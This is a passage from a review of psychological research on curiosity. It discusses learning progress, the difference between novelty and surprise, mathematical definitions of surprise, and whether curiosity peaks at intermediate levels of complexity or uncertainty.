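This does not mean that most players sought progress. The average weight on progress was only slightly positive, at 0.06 in the test group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Many players must therefore have had a negative weight, meaning that they tended to avoid families on which they were improving.

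Of the players who mainly sought progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly sought families they often got wrong. The second group chose the random family increasingly often after about 80 turns. The players were not assigned these strategies, so some other difference between the groups could explain the results.

### Hide-and-seek with adults and children

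Poli and colleagues' own experiment gives more direct evidence that people seek progress. In an online game, 55 adults guessed where three characters would reappear from behind a hedge, and could switch characters whenever they liked. One character's hiding places were scattered, another's were tightly grouped but often moved to a new part of the hedge, and the third's were in between in both scatter and how often they moved. Players received no reward for correct guesses.

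The researchers measured progress by how much a player's error had shrunk since the previous guess. When progress was one standard deviation higher, the odds of leaving the character were 12 percent lower. When players did switch, they tended to choose characters that were newer to them and characters on which they could expect more progress. Novelty had the larger effect (an odds ratio of 2.39, compared with 1.27 for expected progress), although its effect weakened over time. Players least liked the character with the most scattered hiding places, the only one on which their guesses did not improve.

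Expected progress may not be the real reason for players' choices. Poli and colleagues calculated it as the player's latest error minus the error the player could expect to make in the future. If a player usually misses by 4 centimeters and last missed by 10, their expected progress is 6 centimeters. It is high after an unusually bad guess, even if the player has learned nothing and will do better next time only by luck. Players may have returned to a character to make up for a bad miss.

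The game gave less consistent results with young children. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) analyzed data from 87 children who played a touchscreen version. Like the adults, children tended to switch to characters that were newer (odds ratio 1.34) and offered more expected progress (odds ratio 1.42). The size of the errors they could expect did not significantly affect their choices.

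However, the children as a group did not get significantly better at the game. Those who did improve were more likely to leave a character when progress was low, as the hypothesis predicts. Poli and colleagues describe the other children inconsistently, but their statistical estimate and discussion both indicate that these children were more likely to leave when progress was high. They also tended to stay with familiar characters. They may have enjoyed a game they already knew, or may have learned less because they kept playing it.

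People may seek learning progress because it is rewarding in itself. *The Neuroscientific Basis of Flow* (2024) cites research in which rats' learning progress was linked to changes in the activity of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation. In 2022, Poli and colleagues wrote that it was not yet known whether progress activates reward circuits in people.

### How people could estimate their progress

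Learning progress is hard to measure because performance varies by chance. Suppose someone guesses at random between two foods and compares their score on seven guesses with their score on the next eight. The scores will differ by about 20 percentage points on average, even though the person has learned nothing. Comparing two sets of 50 guesses would reduce the average difference to about 8 points, but after 100 guesses, the person may have mastered the task or wasted a lot of time on it.

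Ten and colleagues suggest that people could use easier-to-judge signs that they are about to learn. High uncertainty shows that there is something left to learn, and familiarity suggests that the person knows enough to understand the answer. For skills, people can estimate their chance of success. John Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation holds that people are most motivated when this chance, P, is about one half, because motivation is proportional to P(1 − P). A piano student could use this rule to choose a new piece before practicing it. But the rule would also keep someone predicting coin tosses, so people would still need to notice eventually that they were making no progress.

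Easily judged signs that something can be learned are especially important for trivia. People learn the answer to a trivia question all at once, so they have no record of progress on it. Their curiosity must depend on an expectation that they will learn, which they could base on uncertainty, familiarity or experience with similar questions.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. In Poli and colleagues' formula, progress is negative when errors grow, so people should avoid an activity they are getting worse at. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that any change in performance, for better or worse, should arouse curiosity. For example, a cook whose reliable recipe suddenly starts to fail has good reason to investigate.

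Chartouny and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made exploratory responses about 5 percent of the time while a task was stable, but 40 percent of the time three or four turns after it changed. They also cite a 2023 study of mental arithmetic in which the size of a change, whether for better or worse, predicted people's behavior and pupil size better than improvement alone. But people can also get worse because they are tired, and it would be odd if fatigue made them more curious. They may need to judge why their performance is declining before the decline arouses their curiosity.

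Progress is usually defined as a rate, so the effort that learning requires should matter. If two answers are equally informative but one takes ten times as long to find, a person with limited time should prefer the quicker one. Yet *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) found that expected effort did not affect curiosity. Curiosity may therefore depend on how much people expect to learn rather than how fast. People could still consider effort when deciding whether to look for the answer.

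### New tasks and useless information

Ten and colleagues point out that all these normative theories assume a fixed list of things to learn, whereas people constantly discover new ones. Suppose someone knows two card games, expects to play each half the time, and is 90 percent confident in both. By Dubey and Griffiths's formula, the value of this knowledge is 0.9. If a friend mentions an unfamiliar third game and the person expects to play all three equally often, the value falls to 0.6, although they have forgotten nothing. Someone who wanted only to maximize this number would avoid hearing about new games.

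A defender could reply that the person was going to meet the third game anyway, so their first estimate was too high. This would explain why the person should want to learn a game once they know about it, but not why people invent games or look for questions nobody has asked them. A complete theory would have to include the value of finding new things to learn.

People also seek information they will never use. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of British detective shows, which millions of people watch even though learning who committed a fictional murder can't help them. They suggest that the shows exploit a useful tendency, since knowing who had committed a murder among their own acquaintances would be very important to people. They compare the shows to donuts, which appeal to a taste for sugar and fat that helped people survive when such food was scarce.

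This is plausible for murder mysteries, but almost any useless curiosity could be explained by saying the person overestimates their chance of needing the information. The explanation would be easier to test if it also predicted when people should stop making this mistake. People who repeatedly find that a certain kind of information is useless should lower their estimate and become less curious about it.

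The monkeys that kept choosing useless early signals about their juice are a difficult case for this prediction. Dubey and Griffiths could reply that natural selection, not the individual monkey, sets the value of such information, so an animal could stay curious about something its own experience had shown to be useless.

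## Whether novelty, surprise, uncertainty and complexity are distinct

The properties that arouse curiosity tend to occur together. A strange noise from a car's engine is new to the driver, differs from the hum the driver expected, and could have several causes. Many writers therefore use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably. If the properties always occurred together, or always had the same effects, a theory of curiosity would need only one of them.

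### Memory and expectation

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that novelty and surprise depend on different comparisons. A person or animal has to compare something with what is in memory to tell that it is novel, and with an expectation to be surprised by it. Expectations also come from past experience, but people can notice that one has failed without searching their memories.

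Familiar things can be surprising. A driver who thinks the key fob has just unlocked the car is surprised to find the door locked, although locked car doors are nothing new. Barto and colleagues also describe how the composer Peter Schickele gave a well-known Beethoven theme a banal ending, and listeners burst out laughing. Endings like Schickele's are much more common in music than Beethoven's own, so the listeners were laughing at something familiar that they had not expected in that piece.

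Examples of something novel but not surprising are harder to find. Barto and colleagues think surprise may always accompany novelty, because people always expect something, and they cannot have expected a thing they have never encountered. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, offer a counterexample. If your roommate tells you that the fridge has gone for repair, the kitchen will look new when you get home. It won't surprise you, though, because you can expect something from a description even if you have no memory of seeing it.

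Barto and colleagues also object to the common practice in machine learning of calling an observation novel if its estimated probability is low. Someone who has seen one total eclipse may think they are very unlikely to see another, but a second one would not be novel to them, because they would recognize it immediately.

### The difference in numbers

Suppose a screen alternates between the letters A and B. After ten repetitions of A-B, another B appears. The letter is familiar, since half of the earlier letters were B, but none of those Bs followed another B.

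A simple way to estimate probabilities is to count how often each event has happened and add one to every count, so that no event has a probability of zero. The viewer had seen A follow B nine times and had never seen B follow B. Adding one gives counts of 10 and 1, so the second B had a probability of 1/11 and a surprisal of 3.5 bits.

Suppose a stream of 1,000 letters, made up of A, B, C and D, has contained only ten D's. Each came right after a C, and nothing else has followed a C. When another C appears, the viewer can be fairly sure that D is next. The table compares the two events. Rarity is the negative logarithm of a letter's overall probability, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the letter before it.

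| Event | Overall probability | Rarity | Probability in context | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second B in a row | 11/22 | 1 bit | 1/11 | 3.5 bits |
| A D right after a C | 11/1,004 | 6.5 bits | 11/14 | 0.3 bits |

The D is rare but unsurprising. The C is more likely to surprise the viewer, because it comes without warning. Many researchers measure novelty by rarity, and by that measure the D is highly novel. Barto and colleagues would disagree, because the viewer has already seen ten D's.

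### Eighteen definitions of surprise

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sort them into four categories:

- *Prediction surprise* is the mismatch between a prediction and what happened. Surprisal is one measure of it.
- *Change-point detection surprise* is how strongly an observation suggests that the world has changed.
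- *Confidence-corrected surprise* also takes into account how sure the person was, so a failed prediction counts for more if they were confident.
- *Information gain surprise* is how much an observation changes the person's beliefs.

A mismatch does not always change anyone's beliefs. Suppose that two people see a coin land heads. One is certain that the coin is fair. The other knows that it is biased, but thinks it equally likely to land heads 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time. Both gave heads a probability of one half, so the surprisal is 1 bit for each of them. The first person learns nothing about the coin, while the second now thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it favors heads. *Bayesian surprise*, a widely used measure of belief change, compares the probability of each hypothesis before and after the observation:

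Bayesian surprise = Σ before × log₂(before / after)

This is zero for the first person and 0.74 bits for the second. Barto and colleagues count both surprisal and Bayesian surprise as surprise, because each involves a discrepancy with what the person believed beforehand. But Bayesian surprise is close to what other researchers call learning, so the claim that surprise arouses curiosity could mean either that people seek failed predictions or that they seek to learn.

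Change-point surprise differs from both. It is the probability you would have given an event without experience, divided by the probability you gave it with experience. Suppose a shop has always been closed on Sundays, and you would have given a 1-in-1,000 chance to finding it open one Sunday and the same chance to finding a cow in it. If you had known nothing about the shop, you might have given Sunday opening a chance of one half, but the cow would still have had a chance of 1 in 1,000. Change-point surprise is therefore 500 for the Sunday opening and 1 for the cow, and only the Sunday opening suggests that the shop has changed its routine.

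Researchers cannot always distinguish these definitions experimentally. If one measure always rises when another does, a researcher can predict the same things from either. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that surprisal and change-point surprise always rise together when a person without experience would consider all outcomes equally likely. Most of the tasks they list meet this condition, including the one Xu and colleagues used.

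*Surprise* (2013) proposes that the more mental work people need to explain an event, the more it surprises them. Someone who came home to find their walls a different color would be less surprised if their friends had been smirking for weeks, because they could explain the change as a prank. A defender of theories that explain surprise by probability could reply that the smirking made a prank more likely. An experimenter could test this by giving people the explanation only after the event, when it can no longer affect what they expected.

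### A search for a hidden image

Xu and colleagues tested whether novelty and surprise affect behavior differently. Twelve people moved among 11 images by clicking one of four gray disks below each image. They had to find the shortest way to a goal image. Seven of the images formed a path to the goal. At each of these, one disk led closer to the goal, two led to one of three trap images, and one had no effect. At each trap, three disks led to the same trap or another one, and the fourth led to the start of the path. The participants knew nothing about this layout.

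Someone clicking at random would need about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal. Participants averaged 118 in their first search and soon needed fewer than 20. After five searches, the researchers secretly swapped two images on the path, and the next search took 68 clicks on average.

In the researchers' model of this behavior, people seek novelty as if it were a reward, and surprise determines how fast they learn. An image's novelty is the negative logarithm of its share of all the images seen so far. Surprise depends on how probable an image was, given the previous image and the disk clicked. Since participants kept falling into traps, the trap images soon became the least novel, and the images near the goal were the most novel. People who sought novelty would therefore approach the goal before they knew where it was.

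This model explained the participants' choices better than 12 others, including one of random clicking. In the first search it correctly predicted 51 percent of clicks, compared with 46 percent for the best model in which people sought surprising outcomes and 25 percent by chance. After the swap, a model with novelty but no surprise fitted significantly worse, because people relearned the route faster than it predicted. The estimated learning rate was more than eight times as high after very surprising events as after expected ones. Novelty seems to have guided where people went, and surprise seems to have made them revise what they had learned.

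The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and had usable data from ten people. About 300 milliseconds after an image appeared, novelty and surprise each explained part of the signal that the other did not. The signal began to correlate with novelty earlier, at around 200 milliseconds. This timing difference is less certain because novelty's early effect was not significant in a stricter analysis of each participant's data.

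Twelve people is a small sample, although simulations suggested that it was enough to identify the best model. A more serious problem is that seeking novelty was useful in this task, because participants knew there was a goal and the images they had seldom visited were a sensible place to look for it. They may have sought novelty to find the goal and not out of curiosity. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people might seek uncertainty instead if the task were to make an accurate map. Participants had also seen every image before they started, so the experiment separates surprise from rarity, but not from novelty as Barto and colleagues define it.

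### Varying one property at a time

*Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) points out that novelty and surprise are highly correlated in typical experiments. In a common design, people hear a repeated tone and an occasional odd sound, such as a cow's moo. Researchers have called the brain's response to the odd sound a novelty response. Barto and colleagues object that the participants had all heard a moo before, so they must have been responding to surprise.

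Other experiments in the review separate novelty from surprise more clearly. In people, one EEG response to new stimuli is much smaller when the stimuli are expected. The stimuli are equally new in both cases, so expectation must make the difference. In mice, new stimuli activate neurons that release dopamine. Mice also paid attention to smells that were rare but not new, but these neurons did not respond. Surprise therefore seems to be enough to attract attention, but not to produce all the effects of novelty.

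But the brain does not keep novelty and surprise entirely separate. Researchers recorded from 22 brain regions in macaque monkeys and found that some neurons in every region responded more strongly to surprising images. Often the same neurons did so whether or not the images were also new, but the response was largest when they were.

These experiments measured attention and brain activity, which are only indirect signs of curiosity. Berlyne's experiments with literary quotations came closer to isolating one cause of curiosity, because making the possible authors more equally likely raised both uncertainty and curiosity without making the quotations more novel.

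### The dispute over a "novelty appraisal"

Some psychologists deliberately group these properties together. In *A shared novelty-seeking basis for creativity and curiosity*, Ivancovsky and colleagues argue that similar mechanisms lead curious people to seek new stimuli and creative people to seek new ideas. In their model, curiosity depends on a "novelty appraisal," which includes incongruity, complexity, unexpectedness, obscurity and uncertainty.

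*Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2024) objects that these properties lead to different predictions. Suppose you notice an unfamiliar flag outside a neighbor's house, wonder what it stands for, and forget to look it up. The next day the flag is no longer new, but you still don't know what it means. You should be less curious than the day before if only novelty arouses curiosity, but just as curious if only uncertainty does.

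One day may be too short for a clear test, because novelty comes in degrees and a flag seen only once before is still fairly new. After a month of passing it every morning, someone whose curiosity depended only on novelty would have almost none left, while someone whose curiosity depended only on uncertainty would still be as curious as at first.

Ivancovsky and colleagues could reply that their category describes what first draws attention to a stimulus, and that several properties could do this in the same way. Their model also takes into account whether a person can understand the stimulus and how useful that would be. But such a broad category is difficult to test. Almost anything that makes people curious is new, complex, unexpected or uncertain in some way, so the model could explain nearly any result after the fact.

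Liquin and Lombrozo also argue that how much a person expects to learn is a better predictor of curiosity. In their earlier research, people were most curious when they expected to learn the most, even after the researchers accounted for novelty, surprise and uncertainty. They therefore share the view that these properties arouse curiosity as signs of something to learn.

This is a good explanation of why such different properties could have the same effect. But people may judge how much they will learn partly from how new or uncertain something seems. Expected learning could then predict curiosity best because it combines the other properties, not because it is a separate cause.

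### Complexity and the observer

Complexity differs from uncertainty because a stimulus can have many parts and leave nothing in doubt, as a finished jigsaw puzzle does. An event can also be uncertain without being very complex, like a coin toss.

A stimulus also seems less complex to people who know enough to group its parts. A young child sees twelve separate digits in 149217891945, while a historian may see the years 1492, 1789 and 1945.

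*Curiosity-driven exploration* gives an example that can be worked out in bits. In the repeating sequence AAABAAAB, B is always the rarer letter. But how uncertain viewers are about the next letter depends on how much of the sequence they take into account:

| What the viewer takes into account | Average uncertainty about the next letter |
|---|---|
| Only how often each letter occurs | 0.81 bits |
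| The previous letter | 0.69 bits |
| The previous three letters | 0 bits |

A viewer who has noticed the pattern can predict each letter, although everyone sees the same letters. If the letters were random, with the same proportions of A and B, remembering more of them would not help a viewer predict the next one.

The way people describe an event can also affect how surprising they find it. Barto and colleagues discuss Palm's example of a lottery that draws the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Most people would find this much more surprising than 5, 11, 19, 26, 34 and 41, even though both draws are equally likely. Palm's explanation is that people consider how many possible draws would fit the same description. Only two draws, the six lowest numbers and the six highest, can be described as simply as the first.

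A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible draws. The chance of getting one of two particular draws with an obvious pattern is about 1 in 7 million, which gives a surprisal of 22.7 bits. Almost every other draw fits the description "no obvious pattern," so getting a draw that fits it has almost no surprisal. A player who had bet on 5, 11, 19, 26, 34 and 41 would describe that draw as "my numbers" and be astonished if it came up.

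What people know and expect also changes over time. In *Evoking Interest through Storytelling*, Krendl (2024) notes that the twist in Alfred Hitchcock's *Psycho* surprised audiences in 1960 but is quite predictable to moviegoers today.

Complexity is hard to vary on its own because it depends on the observer. An experimenter can count the parts of a pattern, but the count may not match how viewers group them. Showing a pattern repeatedly to make it less novel can also teach viewers to see it as a whole, which makes it less complex to them. If their curiosity then falls, either change could be the reason.

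### Whether the properties have a common basis

Berlyne defined novelty, surprise, uncertainty and complexity separately but suspected that they all arouse curiosity through conflict. Sharing this mechanism would not make them the same property.

The letter sequences suggest a way to test this idea. When the second B appears, the viewer is prepared for an A, so two responses conflict. D is rare, but the viewer is ready for it when it follows C, so there should be little conflict. Berlyne's theory therefore predicts little curiosity about the D. If people were curious about rare events they had been led to expect, novelty could not work only through conflict.

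Nedergaard and Morales (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, suggest a mathematical connection between novelty and surprise. They study artificial agents that receive an intrinsic reward for visiting a state, such as a position in a maze. Their reward depends on p, the share of its time that the agent spends in that state, and on a parameter α that sets the shape of the curve:

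reward = 4 / (1 − α²) × [(1/p)^((1 + α)/2) − 1]

When α is 0, the reward is 4(1/√p − 1), which is equivalent to an established method of rewarding agents for reaching states they have visited few times. As α approaches −1, the reward approaches −ln p, which is surprisal measured with natural logarithms. Nedergaard and Morales propose that these two values of α correspond to novelty and surprise, making them points on a continuous scale.

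| Share of time in the state | Reward when α = 0 | Reward as α approaches −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1/100 | 36 | 4.61 |

The rarer state earns 9 times as much reward when α is 0, but this ratio falls to about 3.3 as α approaches −1. The parameter α therefore controls how strongly the agent prefers very rare states.

This is a weak argument that novelty and surprise are the same kind of thing. In the first letter sequence, the probability of B is one half overall but 1/11 after another B. Changing α changes how the formula turns a probability into a reward, but not which of these two probabilities it uses. Nedergaard and Morales partly allow for this by linking novelty to models of how observations arise and surprise to models that make predictions, but then α is not the only difference between novelty and surprise. Xu and colleagues also measured novelty as −log p, the form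 that this proposal assigns to surprise.

In the same paper, Nedergaard and Morales connect the two more convincingly by showing that the reward can depend on a prediction made any number of steps ahead. For a prediction one step ahead, and with some assumptions about how outcomes vary, the reward as α approaches −1 is equivalent to ordinary prediction error. As the number of steps increases, the starting point matters less, and the prediction approaches the share of time spent in each state. In the letter example, the viewer gives a probability of 1/11 that a second B will come next, but about one half that B will appear at a given point far in the future.

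Surprise and rarity can therefore both be defined as low probability under a prediction. The prediction uses the immediate context for surprise and ignores it for rarity, and other predictions fall between these two. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that people use both kinds of prediction, for different purposes. Neither surprise nor rarity is novelty in Barto and colleagues' sense, because a person cannot tell from a low probability whether they have met something before.

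## Whether curiosity peaks at intermediate levels

Curiosity might keep rising with novelty, uncertainty and complexity, or it might peak at an intermediate level and then fall, a pattern researchers call an inverted U. Berlyne's Wundt curve has this shape, and so did the curiosity of Kang's students about trivia. Experiments with trivia cannot settle the question, because experimenters do not control what people already know. Other researchers have looked for the peak using sequences and lotteries whose probabilities they set themselves.

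Researchers agree that people and animals tire of what they can fully predict, but disagree about whether curiosity also falls when things are very new, complex or uncertain.

### Infants watching boxes

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants an animated box that repeatedly opened and closed. The box contained a toy the first time it opened. After that, the toy appeared with a probability that was fixed within each sequence but ranged from 0 to 1 across sequences. Each sequence ended when the infant looked away or after one minute, whichever came first.

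The researchers measured the "complexity" of each event by its surprisal for an ideal observer that counts the toys and the empty boxes and adds one to each count.

After ten toys in a row, an eleventh toy has a probability of 11/12 and a surprisal of 0.13 bits, while an empty box has a probability of 1/12 and a surprisal of 3.58 bits. Infants were least likely to look away from events with a surprisal of about 1.25 bits, or a probability of 0.42.

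Boredom alone could produce this result. Before anything has happened, both outcomes have a surprisal of 1 bit, which is near the middle of the scale. Very high and very low values occur only after a run of events, when an infant is more likely to be tired. The researchers therefore statistically controlled for how often infants look away at each point in a sequence. The U-shaped pattern remained, but only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

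The U-shape was clearer in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy popping out of each. It was significant both when the researchers calculated surprisal from how often each toy had appeared and when they calculated it from how often each toy had followed the one before it.

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, in *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention*, repeated the experiment with sounds, such as a flute note or a closing door. Each time a box opened to show the same toy, 34 infants heard one of three sounds. Both ways of calculating surprisal gave a U-shaped curve at first. After the researchers allowed for boredom, the curve remained only in the calculation that took the preceding sound into account. The infants may have been following the order of the sounds and not how often each one occurred, but the result also shows how easily boredom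 can be mistaken for a preference. The researchers discarded 41 percent of the trials because the infant had looked away before the fourth sound.

Infants could also seem, on average, to prefer events of intermediate predictability if some always preferred predictable events and others always preferred surprising ones. In *Rich analysis and rational models*, Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin addressed this by modeling infants one at a time, and found the U within individual infants.

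Kidd and colleagues suggest that the right-hand side of the U explains why infants sometimes prefer a familiar thing to a new one. In the classic account, they do so while they are still learning the familiar thing. But Raz, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for familiarity preferences after partial exposure to visual concepts*, found no such preference in infants or preschoolers. This weakens one argument for the U but doesn't refute the U, since the new things may not have been complex enough to put the children off.

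### Older children, monkeys and adults

Cubit, Canale and colleagues, in *Visual Attention Preference for Intermediate Predictability in Young Children*, tested 72 children aged three to six with unfamiliar objects that popped out of four windows. These children also looked away most from very predictable and very surprising events. The table shows how much more likely infants and children were to look away from events one standard deviation above or below average surprisal, based on the U-shaped part of each model.

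| Experiment | Surprisal based on frequency | Surprisal based on the preceding event |
|---|---|---|
| One box, 42 infants | 5% | Not tested |
| Three boxes, 30 infants | 31% | 43% |
| Sounds, 34 infants | 1% (not significant) | 15% |
| Four windows, 72 children | 6% | 6% |

The models for the three boxes and the four windows also allow the U to be lopsided. With surprisal calculated from frequencies, infants' attention was greatest at 0.4 standard deviations above average surprisal, and children's at 0.6. At two standard deviations above average, infants were about twice as likely to look away as at 0.4, but children were only 13 percent more likely to than at 0.6. Predictability therefore explains little of when older children stop watching.

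Cubit and colleagues found no difference in this preference between younger and older children, or between those with higher and lower scores on tests of attention and processing speed. They based this on whether the uncertainty bands around two curves overlapped. Curves can differ significantly even when their bands overlap, so this is weak evidence that the preference stays the same as children develop.

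In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) showed similar sequences to five monkeys, which received a little water every 1.5 seconds regardless of where they looked. The monkeys looked away most from very predictable and very surprising events, and turned fastest toward moderately surprising ones. After the researchers controlled for other influences, such as the distance between one object and the next, both patterns held for surprisal based on frequency, but neither held clearly for surprisal based on the preceding event.

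Adults behave similarly in some tasks. Ten and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred somewhat predictable stimuli to entirely predictable or entirely random ones. In one of these, by Geana and colleagues in 2016, people became more bored when a task gave them little useful information. Westgate and Wilson found in 2018 that people are also bored by tasks that are too easy or too hard for them. According to *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*, adults also favor images of medium complexity. But liking an image, or not being bored by a task, is not the same as wanting to know something about it.

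### Curiosity about lotteries

Curiosity about the outcome of a lottery does not seem to peak at intermediate levels of uncertainty. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with 100 people in total. They showed participants a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, with splits ranging from 18 and 2 to 10 and 10. Each color stood for an amount of money, from 10 to 90 cents, that the person would gain or lose if the computer drew that color. Participants rated how curious they were about each draw. Their ratings did not affect whether they saw the result, and they gained or lost the money whether or not they saw it.

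Curiosity rose steadily with uncertainty. In a fourth experiment, 34 people could see a result only if they waited an extra three to six seconds. They too were more willing to wait when the outcome was more uncertain.

The researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the possible payments. For two colors, this is:

variance = p(1 − p) × (difference between the two amounts)²

Here p is the proportion of red marbles. If a vase holds ten marbles of each color, with one color worth 10 cents per marble and the other 90, the variance is 0.25 × 80² = 1,600. With 18 of one color and 2 of the other, it falls to 576. But if the split is even and the marbles are worth 50 and 70 cents, the variance is only 100, although the color is as hard to predict as in the first vase. Some of the rise in curiosity may therefore have come from how much money depended on the draw.

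People were also more curious about good news. On a four-point scale, their curiosity averaged 0.26 to 0.70 points higher for gains than for losses. In the fourth experiment, they waited for 55 percent of gains and 36 percent of losses. They were more willing to wait when the likely gain was larger, and less willing when the likely loss was larger. The researchers suggest that people savor the prospect of a gain and dread that of a loss.

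In three of the four experiments, uncertainty increased curiosity about equally for gains and losses, and the fourth gave mixed evidence. People therefore seem to have two separate motives, to reduce uncertainty and to hear good news. An uncertain loss can arouse more curiosity than a nearly certain gain, even though people would rather hear about the gain.

### Interest and confusion

The psychologist Paul Silvia offers an explanation of why curiosity falls at high complexity in some cases but not in others. He uses "interest" to mean a momentary feeling much like curiosity, not a lasting involvement with a subject. In his theory, interest is an emotion that depends on two judgments, or *appraisals*, that something is new or complex and that one can understand it. Something new that a person feels unable to understand causes confusion instead.

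Silvia tested the theory in four experiments, published in 2005 as *What Is Interesting?*, using random polygons, visual art and poetry. People were most interested in things they found complex and felt able to understand. This held whether Silvia measured interest by ratings, choices or behavior. These two judgments did not predict how much people enjoyed the things, so the theory seems to describe interest rather than pleasure in general.

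In one of the experiments, people read an obscure poem, some with a hint about its meaning. Those with the hint felt more able to understand the poem and found it more interesting. This is better evidence than ratings alone, because people who are interested in a poem may persuade themselves that they understand it. But the hint also told readers what the poem was about, which may itself have interested them.

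Suppose, for illustration, that interest equals complexity multiplied by the ability to understand, and that complexity runs from 0 to 1. If a beginner's ability to understand is 1 − complexity, interest peaks at a complexity of 0.5. If an expert's ability is 1 − complexity/2, interest rises all the way to the most complex item. The same ten paintings could therefore produce a peak at intermediate complexity for the beginner but not for the expert.

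This fits research on infants. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* cites earlier studies in which infants generally preferred more complex patterns, and the most complex level they preferred increased with age. It also fits the lottery results. Everyone understands a vase of marbles, however uncertain the draw, so greater uncertainty should not confuse people and make them less curious.

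### What the studies put on the horizontal axis

Researchers who find a peak and researchers who find a steady rise have often measured different things:

| Study | Horizontal axis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kang's trivia questions | Confidence in a guess | Peak |
| Kidd's boxes | Surprisal of the event just seen | Peak |
| van Lieshout's lotteries | Variance of the possible payments | Rise |

van Lieshout and colleagues contrast their result with Kang's, but much of the difference is in the choice of axis. When the amounts of money stay the same, the variance of a lottery depends on p(1 − p), the expression that Kang's team used for uncertainty about a guess. If we plotted curiosity about the lotteries against the proportion of red marbles, it would peak at one half. If we plotted the students' curiosity against P(1 − P), it would rise.

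Researchers still disagree about whether people are curious when they know almost nothing. Kang's students were not, but van Lieshout and colleagues suggest that the students may have had no interest in the subjects they knew least about. The lottery experiments cannot test this, because participants always knew every possible outcome and its probability.

The infant experiments do not show that curiosity falls at high uncertainty either. After ten toys in a row, the ideal observer is fairly sure of seeing another, and the entropy of its prediction is only 0.41 bits. An empty box then has a surprisal of 3.58 bits. The most surprising events in these experiments therefore came when the observer was least uncertain. If infants look away from them, they are reacting to what has just happened, not to uncertainty about what will happen next.

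The range of complexity tested also matters. In the study of natural scenes, the amount of edge in a photograph, which correlates with how complex adults find it, affected how long older infants looked, but not younger infants or toddlers. The researchers suggest that their photographs may not have covered the range in which the younger infants have a preference. Similarly, an experimenter who shows only fairly simple pictures may see interest rise with complexity without finding out whether it would fall at higher levels.

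### When a curve is a peak

Most of these studies test for a peak by fitting an equation with a squared, or *quadratic*, term:

curiosity = a + bx + cx²

If c is significantly below zero, the line bends downward, and researchers often conclude that there is an inverted U. (For looking away, the signs are reversed.) But a line that rises steeply and then levels off also bends downward. In the invented example below, the best-fitting quadratic curve falls even though curiosity never does.

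| Complexity | Actual curiosity | Quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The fitted curve peaks at a complexity of about 3.2, well within the range of the data, so even checking where it peaks would not reveal the mistake. With enough participants, the quadratic term would be highly significant.

A better test is whether curiosity rises on one side of the supposed peak and falls on the other. In 2018, Uri Simonsohn proposed fitting one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. The data support an inverted U only if the first line slopes significantly upward and the second significantly downward.

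Wu and colleagues infer a "genuine U" in monkeys' reaction times from a significant quadratic term. In their controlled model of looking away, the linear term was more than twice as large as the quadratic term, which was only just significant (p = 0.04). The monkeys mainly looked away less as events became more surprising. A separate test is needed to establish whether they began to look away more at the top of the range.

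The infant studies provide somewhat better evidence for a peak. The researchers fitted both a quadratic and a flexible curve that could have taken any smooth shape, and the flexible curve also turned up at both ends. But neither this curve nor the main test in the visual experiments accounted for each infant contributing many observations. This tends to make results look more certain than they are, which is a particular problem for the one-box result at p = 0.049. The analyses of individual infants by Piantadosi and colleagues are therefore important to the case for a peak.

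### The peak as a by-product

Ten and colleagues think people seek knowledge rather than intermediate levels for their own sake. In their account, the peak appears when people can learn most about things they partly know. For example, there should be no peak when people learn fastest at the start and everything is equally useful.

The peak also depends on what else is available. Suppose a pianist's skill follows an S-shaped curve, with improvement equal to the learning rate times b(1 − b), where b is competence. A half-mastered piece with a learning rate of 1 offers a gain of 0.25, while a piece with a competence of 0.2 and a learning rate of 2 offers 0.32. The pianist should choose the less familiar piece, even though each piece is most worth practicing when half mastered.

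This account explains the mixed evidence better than a universal peak does, but its flexibility makes it harder to refute. Ten and colleagues think logic and mathematics are the best way to judge normative theories, whereas data can contradict process theories. The testable claim is that people's curiosity roughly follows how much they can learn.

An experimenter could test whether the peak is a by-product of seeking knowledge by inventing equally useful skills whose learning curves are known in advance. People would learn some fastest at the start and others fastest halfway through. If they preferred half-mastered skills in both cases, the peak would not be a by-product of seeking knowledge. Dubey and Griffiths's trivia experiment came close to this test, and its results fit the by-product account, but a version without payment would be more convincing.

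Kidd and colleagues acknowledge that the U in infants' attention could come from an automatic filter that discards events too surprising to be trustworthy, without infants seeking out what they can learn. If infants are seeking knowledge, practice with a kind of sequence should move their preference toward more complex examples. A preference that stayed at the same surprisal however much they had learned would favor the filter.

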